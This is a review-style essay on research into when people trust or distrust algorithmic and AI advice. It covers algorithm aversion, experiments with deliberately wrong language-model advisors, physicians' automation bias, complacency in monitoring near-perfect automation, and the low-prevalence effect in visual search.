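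Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. This fits the larger drops in the table for forecasts about students, which were much less accurate than those about airline traffic. The finding also implies that aversion should fade as an advisor approaches perfection, because such an advisor offers the best chance of a nearly perfect answer. In a field such as investing, though, even the best possible advisor would often be wrong, and people might still prefer a human who could get lucky.

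The explanation doesn't account for all of the earlier results, because seeing the model's errors put some people off even when they thought it had a better chance of a perfect forecast. In Study 3b, people in every condition thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among those who expected it to make perfect forecasts more often than they would, 63% of people who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

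People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

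Participants who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed it by 4.7 on average. The groups with some control did better overall because far more of them used the model, even though people's changes often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. In a later experiment, the amount people could adjust the forecasts did not affect whether they chose the model. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts kept their confidence after the model erred, and limiting the adjustments led to better long-run accuracy than leaving them unlimited.

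This makes it harder to explain aversion as a simple dislike of machines. Someone who disliked all algorithms would have little reason to accept one just because she could change its answers by a few points. People may mainly want to be able to step in when an answer looks wrong. If the advisor is far better than they are, most of their changes would make its answers worse, so it would matter more to limit tightly how much they can change.

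### When people favour the algorithm

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference in 2019, mainly using the revision design. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read a number that supposedly came from either an algorithm or other people. The number was the same under both labels. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in forecasts of songs' popularity and of romantic attraction.

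The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as most of Dietvorst's participants did. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who forecast for a living. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than the general public did, which made their estimates less accurate. They may have overestimated themselves relative to the algorithm, even if they were right to think they could outperform an amateur.

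Logg's participants saw no errors before deciding how much weight to give the advice. Dietvorst's control group was in much the same position and also had more confidence in the model than in the human. The results are therefore compatible. People often initially expect an algorithm to do better than a person, and they lower that expectation when they see it make errors.

People who never see a machine advisor's errors are in a position closer to that of Logg's participants, which suggests that they will rely on it more than on a person giving the same advice. But the experiments tested the effect of a label with no track record behind it. Someone who has read 500 apparently correct answers has more evidence about the advisor, so the weight of 0.45 that participants gave the advice after reading one number is a poor guide to how much she would rely on it.

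### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

One popular explanation for the drop in trust is that people expect machines to be perfect and stop trusting them after one mistake. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed it in 2002, calling the prior expectation of perfection the "perfect automation schema". In three experiments, nearly 275 students searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid or a human one. The students rated the automated aid more favourably, but were more likely to neglect it than the human one when making decisions. The researchers reasoned that a machine's errors stand out more to people who believe it shouldn't make any. They inferred the schema from this mismatch between ratings and behaviour and did not measure it directly.

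In 2015, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure the perfect automation schema. One part covers high expectations, such as the belief that automated systems rarely make mistakes. The other covers all-or-none thinking, such as the belief that a system that makes one mistake is useless. Scores on the two parts were only weakly related, which suggests that the schema is not a single outlook. In two studies with imperfect aids, people who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors, but people with higher expectations did not.

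Later research with the same two scales seems to show the opposite. In two experiments with a simulated robot and a survey of F-16 pilots, people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking had no positive relationship with trust. The pilots rated a system that takes over the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground.

Both sets of results can be right, because Merritt's concerns how far trust falls after an error and the later one concerns how much people trust a machine in the first place. A person with high expectations may trust a dependable system from the start and forgive an occasional failure. Someone who thinks in all-or-none terms may trust it no more than others do and stop using it after the first mistake. If an advisor seldom makes visible errors, all-or-none thinking could go unnoticed for years.

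Dietvorst's data suggest that most people are less extreme than the phrase "perfect automation" implies. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, which was well short of perfect but far more than the 6 or so it managed. People who had watched it make 10 forecasts still expected about 15. Many of them also continued to bet on the model, so they had not written it off after one error.

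Tobias Rieger, Eileen Roesler and Dietrich Manzey questioned whether people start out with high trust in machines. In three experiments published in 2022, participants worked on loan decisions, X-ray images or the control of an industrial process, with support from a person, an AI or conventional software. Participants trusted the person more than the AI or the software in all three settings. Rieger and colleagues called this an "imperfect automation schema", in which people expect technology to fall short.

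People's expectations of machines probably depend on the task, so no single schema describes them all. Students may think a machine is good at searching photographs, and people may prefer a human for decisions that someone has to take responsibility for. Trust can fall further after an error if it was higher to begin with, so an experiment that measures trust only after the error can't show whether trust fell sharply or was already low.

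### Judging machines by what people find easy

People's trust in an AI depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. In work first released in 2024, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that when people generalise from one AI result to the next, they assume that tasks which are easy or hard for humans are also easy or hard for the AI. People lose too much confidence in the AI when it fails at something easy for humans, and gain too much when it succeeds at something humans find hard.

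When a human advisor makes a simple mistake, it is usually good evidence that the advisor is unskilled. Suppose that 2% of skilled accountants and 40% of unskilled ones would get a simple sum wrong. A client who is 90% sure that her accountant is skilled sees him make such a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is skilled falls from 90% to about 31%.

Now suppose that strong AI systems fail at the same sum 10% of the time and weak ones 15% of the time, because this kind of sum is awkward for all of them. After a failure, the odds that an AI is strong fall only from 9:1 to 6:1, which is a probability of 86%. A client who judges the AI as she would an accountant will put the probability at 31% and may give up an excellent advisor.

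Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with an AI that answered parents' questions. Some of its unhelpful answers were close to what a parent had asked about, and others seemed further off. Both kinds were equally uninformative about how good the AI was, but parents lost more trust in it after the answers that seemed further off, and they used it less afterwards.

People can trust a superhuman advisor too much or too little when they generalize from its performance on one kind of problem to another. Its successes on hard problems lead them to trust it on easier ones where they should still check, and a silly mistake can then make them lose more trust in it than they should. The Go program KataGo plays well elsewhere but has a weakness with rings of stones, which shows why neither inference is safe. A user would do best to trust it less only in positions with rings, but she would need to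 know which kinds of question resemble the one it got wrong.

### What the meta-analyses explain

Two reviews published in 2025 pooled hundreds of these comparisons. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that a randomly chosen person judging an AI would respond less favourably than a randomly chosen person judging the alternative about 56% of the time. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50%.

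Responses varied widely around this average. They were most negative towards robots and other AI with a physical form, and more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. Aversion was weaker in more realistic studies. It also shrank over the years, most clearly in judgements of performance and competence, and was close to zero in the most recent studies. Part of the classic finding of aversion may therefore reflect the technology of the time and the artificial settings of the experiments.

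Xin Qin and colleagues proposed that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at a task and the task doesn't seem to call for attention to the individual. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, they found this pattern in an analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, in which coders rated each task on both conditions. Forecasting a product's sales meets both, but diagnosing skin cancer doesn't, because people want a doctor who considers their own case, even where AI performs at least as well.

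Dietvorst's results fit this rule. Participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but saw no advantage, or a slight disadvantage, when the cases were states. The drop after seeing the model perform was also larger for students. But student success was harder to predict than airline traffic, so Dietvorst and Bharti's explanation also fits the results. An experiment would have to vary how personal a task is while keeping its predictability constant to tell the two explanations apart.

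Qin's evidence has the same limitation on a larger scale. The ratings cover tasks that earlier researchers chose, and tasks that feel personal may also differ in what is at stake or who takes the blame, so the rule is better at predicting where aversion will appear than at explaining what causes it.

If the rule is right, better performance can remove only one of the two obstacles. Patients might still choose a less accurate doctor over an AI with an excellent diagnostic record because they think the AI would treat them as an average case. They may believe its record comes from patients unlike them, even if they don't doubt its accuracy or find it eerie.

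### Preferring a human and following a machine

Most of these studies record either which advisor people prefer or how far they follow one. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes (2023) measured both in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, using two investment games with real money at stake. In one, 138 participants each played 32 rounds; in the other, 578 each played 26. In each round, a player decided how much to invest, saw advice from a human or an AI and made a final decision. Players also rated their preference on a scale from 0 for an AI advisor to 100 for a human one.

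In the first game, the average preference was 57, slightly in favour of humans. The average weight on advice was 0.43 and did not differ between human and machine advisors. The second game gave the same results. Players with a strong preference did, however, give more weight to advice from the kind of advisor they favoured. Players' stated intentions for using the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisors did.

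A 2026 paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* covers three experiments with more than 1,250 people. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that most participants said they would rather have a human advisor, and that the experimenters then randomly assigned them a human or an AI. In all three experiments, the AI's advice influenced participants about as much as the human's. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but they were no less influenced by the AI's advice.

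Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike the technology for reasons largely unrelated to whether a particular recommendation looks sensible. Random assignment helps to show this because it gave AI advice to people who would never have asked for it. Distrust did not reduce the AI's influence in the experiments. But the experiments did not examine whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable, so it is unclear whether distrustful people were any better at spotting bad advice.

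*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a larger gap between preference and behaviour. In three paid experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their advisor, most picked the professional. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about what AI can do, which people resolve only when they see its recommendations.

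The preference for ChatGPT's advice weakened when participants saw interim results for their investments, which distracted them from the quality of the advice. Because a sound recommendation can lose money through bad luck, even an investment advisor that always made the best possible recommendation would soon appear to make mistakes.

A preference for humans still affects whom people consult, and a person who dislikes AI may never ask it for advice. But if an employer or a bank shows her an AI's recommendation anyway, she may follow it as readily as anyone else.

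## Experiments with language models that give wrong advice

When a machine is usually right, it's hard to tell whether people follow its advice because they judge it to be good or because they accept any advice it gives. Experimenters can separate the two by making the machine wrong on purpose. Several groups have recently done this with language models, which produce fluent arguments for their answers, whereas the advisors in most earlier experiments gave only a number.

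### Five conversations with a right or wrong advisor

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how reliance changes as people gain experience with a model. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to make false statements.

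The first four conversations gave the model a track record. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Some groups learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many people ended up with the model's answer to the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Model right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 out of 4 | Right 0 out of 4 |
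|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (Experiment 1) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (Experiment 2) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure of (Experiment 3) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had right and was sure of (Experiment 3) | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied more on a model that had been right before. Without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and confirmed that it mattered. It also included groups who saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is: A". Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but feedback had much the same effect in those groups.

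In the third experiment, the model's final answer was always wrong, and participants had started out 95% confident in the right one. After the model had been right four times, 67% of participants who received feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. Feedback did help protect people from a bad advisor, which misled 21% of those who received feedback and 48% of those who didn't. With roughly 50 people in each group, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

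Many of those who switched had good reason to. The model had disagreed with them twice before, and both times they learned that they had been confidently wrong. For someone who starts with no idea who will be right in such disagreements, Laplace's rule of succession puts the model's chance of being right in the next one at (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75%.

The 61% in the first experiment is harder to defend. These people knew the model had been wrong four times in a row. They were unsure of their own answers, but Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 40% would have switched by chance. With two options, an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the user can pick the other answer. Four errors don't prove that the fifth answer will be wrong too, but they give no reason to follow it.

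### Trust that starts high

Reliance on the model began high and fell only when people learned of errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the model once it had proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the model won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% after four correct answers, an increase that could be due to chance. A later comparison, which matched the two points for how often the model was arguing for the correct answer, suggested a clearer rise, from 74% to 90%. In the first experiment, the always-wrong model won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

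This resembles the algorithm-aversion experiments, where confidence in the model also started high and dropped after visible errors. A simple learning rule, in which people adjust their trust in proportion to how much an outcome surprises them, would produce the same pattern. If someone gives the model an 80% chance of being right, a correct answer is a surprise of 0.2 and a wrong one a surprise of 0.8, so an error lowers her trust four times as much as a correct answer raises it. She has little reason to adjust her trust if nobody tells her which answers were right.

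People without feedback had some sense of whether the model was right. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the model persuaded them in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who resisted a bad argument did not become more suspicious in later conversations. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong model as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often.

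People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated their expertise in the subject more highly were not. The model persuaded participants more often when it flattered them, although the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants defending answers assigned in the same way. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. Giving four correct answers also increased the model's influence more than the humans'. People sided with the model in 90% of final disagreements after a perfect record and 55% after a half-right one, compared with 51% and 45% for the human advisors.

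The researchers told nobody which kind of advisor they had, so a preference for machines probably doesn't explain this gap. Nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. About half of those who talked to a person also guessed AI, but this belief made little difference to whether the person persuaded them. The model argued better, writing messages about four times as long and using mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Even when defending a correct answer, human advisors said something false in 35% of conversations. The experiment compared a capable model with laypeople, and human experts might have done much better.

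### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer, whereas Jones's participants had to choose one of two answers. The researchers asked 3,132 people about six small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details rarely mentioned online, and the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Some participants could consult the model and others had no AI.

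In the second experiment, people who asked for help saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier. People without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. Across all groups with no money at stake, people got 27.5% of answers right without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

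These participants faced no penalty for a wrong guess, so they had little reason not to type in a plausible answer that was already on the screen. The fall in "I don't know" answers is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement. The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence, because it means some people who knew the right answer, or could have worked it out, gave the model's answer instead.

In three of the experiments, some groups earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining, so answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. In the first experiment to repeat these rules beside every question, people without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, while people with AI declined 8% and got 16% right. These averages work out to a loss over six questions of about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

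Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In that experiment, they consulted the model on an average of 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. People who fully believed that the model knew best would have had no reason to consult it less when accuracy paid, so some participants apparently had doubts that they acted on only when money was at stake. The AI's effect was about as large in the last experiment, where its answer appeared without anyone asking for it. The share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without money at stake and from 39% to 7% with it.

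Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether participants behaved sensibly depends on what they had reason to believe, and they didn't know the advice was wrong. Many had probably found chatbots reliable on factual questions before. Three more advanced models that the researchers checked often answered the same film questions correctly, except for the hardest question.

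### Errors that simple arithmetic would expose

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 participants seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer, but people can check the answers for themselves. In the test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. An assistant built on GPT-4o randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

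In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers (77%) than people without AI (65%).

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They treat AI as a third system of thought, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents as an addition to intuition and deliberation. The experimental results don't depend on that theory.

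The 79.8% figure exaggerates how much the assistant misled people, because many would have given the same wrong answers anyway, and those who consulted it may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% in the share of problems solved is a better measure. Wrong advice made people miss about three in ten of the problems they would otherwise have solved. This is overreliance in the narrow sense, because similar people had solved those problems unaided.

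In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and were told after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right from wrong answers as well as more suspicious. They received the bonus and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped more. Even with both, they solved only 45.5% of problems when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a problem without an assistant.

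### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice also affects doctors, who know far more about their cases than most people know about film details. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of computerised decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect clinical decision by about a quarter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

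*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional resources as they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

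Physicians who received error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations were altered in three cases. If all the harm fell on those three cases, the second group still got about 62% of them right. Many physicians therefore either resisted the wrong advice or never looked at it. The trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped.

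Other researchers did include people without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students correct, misleading or no AI explanations. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly raise it. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, gained more from right answers than they lost from wrong ones.

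Warnings about particular cases may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

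Doctors may find a model's own errors easier to catch than errors planted by researchers. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They usually caught these fabrications and often described them as mild, as when AMIE assumed a patient's sex. Because the figure relies on their reports, it may leave out errors that nobody noticed.

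### Learning to correct an AI's confidence scores

An AI can warn users about possible errors by stating how confident it is, but it often overstates its confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score. They had to say whether the AI was right, and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help participants judge the AI's answer. Over 50 trials, the AI was right about half the time.

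For one group, the AI was more likely right than wrong when its score was above 50%. A second group had an overconfident AI, for which the threshold was about 75%, and a third had an underconfident AI, for which it was about 25%. A fourth group had a reversed scale, on which a low score meant that the AI was probably right.

People learned to correct for both overconfidence and underconfidence in the AI. With the overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and with the underconfident AI it rose from 62% to 88%. Both groups ended up about as accurate as the people with the standard scale. With the reversed scale, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%. In that group, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

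Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of how people translate the AI's score, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its scores. After each outcome, she adjusts both in proportion to her surprise, following the learning rule described earlier. At the start, participants typically assumed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. A person can largely correct for the AI's overconfidence by lowering b. The reversed scale requires w to change from positive to negative. In participants who failed to make this change, w ended up near zero, which means they had learned to ignore the scores rather than read them backwards.

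This was an easy setting for learning, because someone who read the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, and participants saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. With an advisor that errs 2% of the time, they would have seen about one error and learned little about what its scores look like when it is wrong.

### Following a source that is usually right

Following a good source means accepting some of its mistakes, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants solved 45.8% of the problems alone, 71.0% with right advice and 31.5% with wrong advice, so access to the assistant improves average accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time. Even their assistant, which was right about half the time, raised average accuracy to roughly 51%. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 98% of the time, they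 would solve about 70% of the problems.

This defence applies to many participants in these experiments. Marcoccia's participants and Jones's groups without feedback had no reliable way to learn that this model was worse than others they had used. The physicians had no feedback either, although their training and reference books gave them a better chance of catching the errors.

The defence is much weaker for people who knew that their advisor was often wrong. In Jones's first experiment, 61% accepted the model's answer after four known errors. Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the best evidence here of people relying on an AI more than they had reason to. Participants got feedback that showed the assistant's mistakes, earned money for accuracy, and could check the answers with simple arithmetic, but they still accepted about 58% of the wrong answers they consulted.

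Experiments built around wrong advice are poorly suited to detecting the underuse of good advice, since everyone who resists wrong advice does better. In the research on underused advice described by the University of Milano-Bicocca, people especially underused advice from the best advisors, and telling them how good an advisor was did not solve the problem.

The advisors in these experiments were also far worse than good AI systems. Apart from those that were always right until the final question, most were wrong between 30% and 100% of the time. We can't infer from these results how often people would accept an error from an advisor that makes one mistake in 50 answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right. The closest group is the 67% in Jones's third experiment, but the advisor's record there was only four correct answers.

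The stakes in these experiments were also low. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, laypeople in the other experiments earned at most small sums for it, and the Pakistani physicians' patients were fictitious. People might check advice more carefully when an error could cost them their savings or harm a patient.

Most participants also spent only minutes with the AI, too little time to form habits. MIT News describes a study of people who used AI to judge whether news was accurate. The researchers classed about a fifth of participants as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. Roughly a quarter of all participants felt they were getting better at detecting false news even as their performance declined.

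## Experiments on watching a machine that almost never fails

Since the early 1990s, human-factors researchers have studied how people supervise machines over longer periods, often using flight simulations. A participant watches an automated process for half an hour or more and has to notice when it fails. Because there may be nothing to correct for most of that time, these experiments come closer than any others to testing how people respond to a long record without errors.

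### A simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation badly because it performs consistently. In two experiments, 40 people operated a simple PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice the abnormal gauge and respond.

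For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56%). For others, it switched between these two rates every 10 minutes. Participants with the varying routine caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for those with a constant routine. This gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the malfunctions the routine missed, however reliable it was.

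The constant groups included people whose routine missed almost half of all malfunctions, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of steady performance rather than high performance. Even the better routine missed a malfunction about every five minutes, so it was far from appearing flawless. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a follow-up by May and colleagues that varied the automation's reliability. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who monitored the gauges without automation.

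### One failure in a long clean run

In a 1996 experiment by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants who also had manual tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed when it came late in the session than early. The design resembles real supervision of a dependable machine, but because each person contributes a single hit or miss, it can't distinguish someone who had stopped watching from someone who happened to be looking at another gauge.

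Bailey and Scerbo (2007) used more realistic reliability and gave people more experience with the system. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. The second study tested whether they would notice a single failure over three sessions. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the article, reports that realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. With highly reliable systems, people's monitoring continued to worsen as they gained experience. Monitoring was also worse when the displays were harder to interpret.

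Trust rose with reliability, and people who trusted the system more monitored it less well. But Bailey measured trust rather than manipulating it, and a very reliable system both raises trust and gives people less practice at spotting failures. Trust and poor monitoring could therefore rise together even if neither caused the other.

In an experiment on automated driving by Moritz Körber and colleagues (2018), forty drivers used the same simulated car after reading an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust in it. Drivers in the high-trust group looked at the road less. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they reacted more than a second later on average, and six of them hit it, compared with none in the low-trust group. The car behaved identically for both groups, so a favourable description was enough to make people less ready for a failure, even without a long record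 of reliability.

Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues' experiment on "near-perfect automation" came closest to testing a flawless machine. For 40 minutes, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds that made only two mistakes in total. The automation missed one target, which 34% of participants noticed, and flagged one that wasn't there, which 67% noticed. As with other errors of omission, the missed target put no flag on the screen for participants to question.

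People who caught the automation's mistakes trusted it less afterwards, and people who missed them trusted it more. An unnoticed error therefore had the same effect on trust as a correct result. A supervisor who watches less will see fewer errors, and because the automation then seems more reliable, she has more reason to watch even less.

### Attention moves to other work

In the 1993 experiments, people with only the gauges to watch did well, so those with other tasks probably missed failures because they were attending to the flying and the fuel. In later studies that Merritt and colleagues review, eye trackers showed that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display. Two groups of researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures if their attention was on the manual tasks.

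General trust in machines may be a poor predictor of who will shift attention in this way. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems when they were busy. People's attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers moderately well (|r| = 0.42), but their general tendency to trust machines did not. However, the situations were imagined, and people may overestimate how often they would check.

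This mechanism matters for AI because people often give a task to a machine so that they can do something else. A supervisor with one screen and no other duties may monitor the machine well for an hour, but an employer would save little by automating the work and then paying someone to watch all of it.

### People miss a larger share of rare targets

Even people with only one task miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

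If people reviewing an AI's answers missed errors at the same rates, a better AI would still leave fewer errors in the finished work. Reviewers would miss 16 errors from an AI that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 answers, and 3 from one that is wrong in 10. But the number of errors they caught would fall twelvefold, from 84 to 7, which would make the AI's tenfold improvement look larger than it was.

The effect also occurs among people who search for a living. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, as well as in drivers looking for hazards, and notes that researchers have found it hard to reduce. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, summarised in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same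 cancers in a test where cancers were common. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, because clinical work also differs from a test in its interruptions and time pressure.

People who reliably find common targets still seem to miss rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a mobile game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, concluded that players adjusted to how often each kind of item appeared. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. By analogy, an editor who often catches an AI's clumsy phrasing could still overlook a rare invented quotation.

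### Why rarity causes misses

Early work on the effect pointed to a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Some change of this kind is sensible. Let p be the share of images that contain a target. Suppose an object looks suspicious, and the evidence ratio is how many times likelier it is to look that way if it is a target than if it is harmless. A searcher who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes low should report it when

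evidence ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a screener should report a target only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1 if half of the images contain targets, or 99 if one in a hundred does. As targets become rarer, she should therefore let more doubtful objects pass, even though she will miss a larger share of the targets. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is back to 1. Evans and colleagues also considered the effect probably useful in everyday life and harmful in tasks such as cancer screening.

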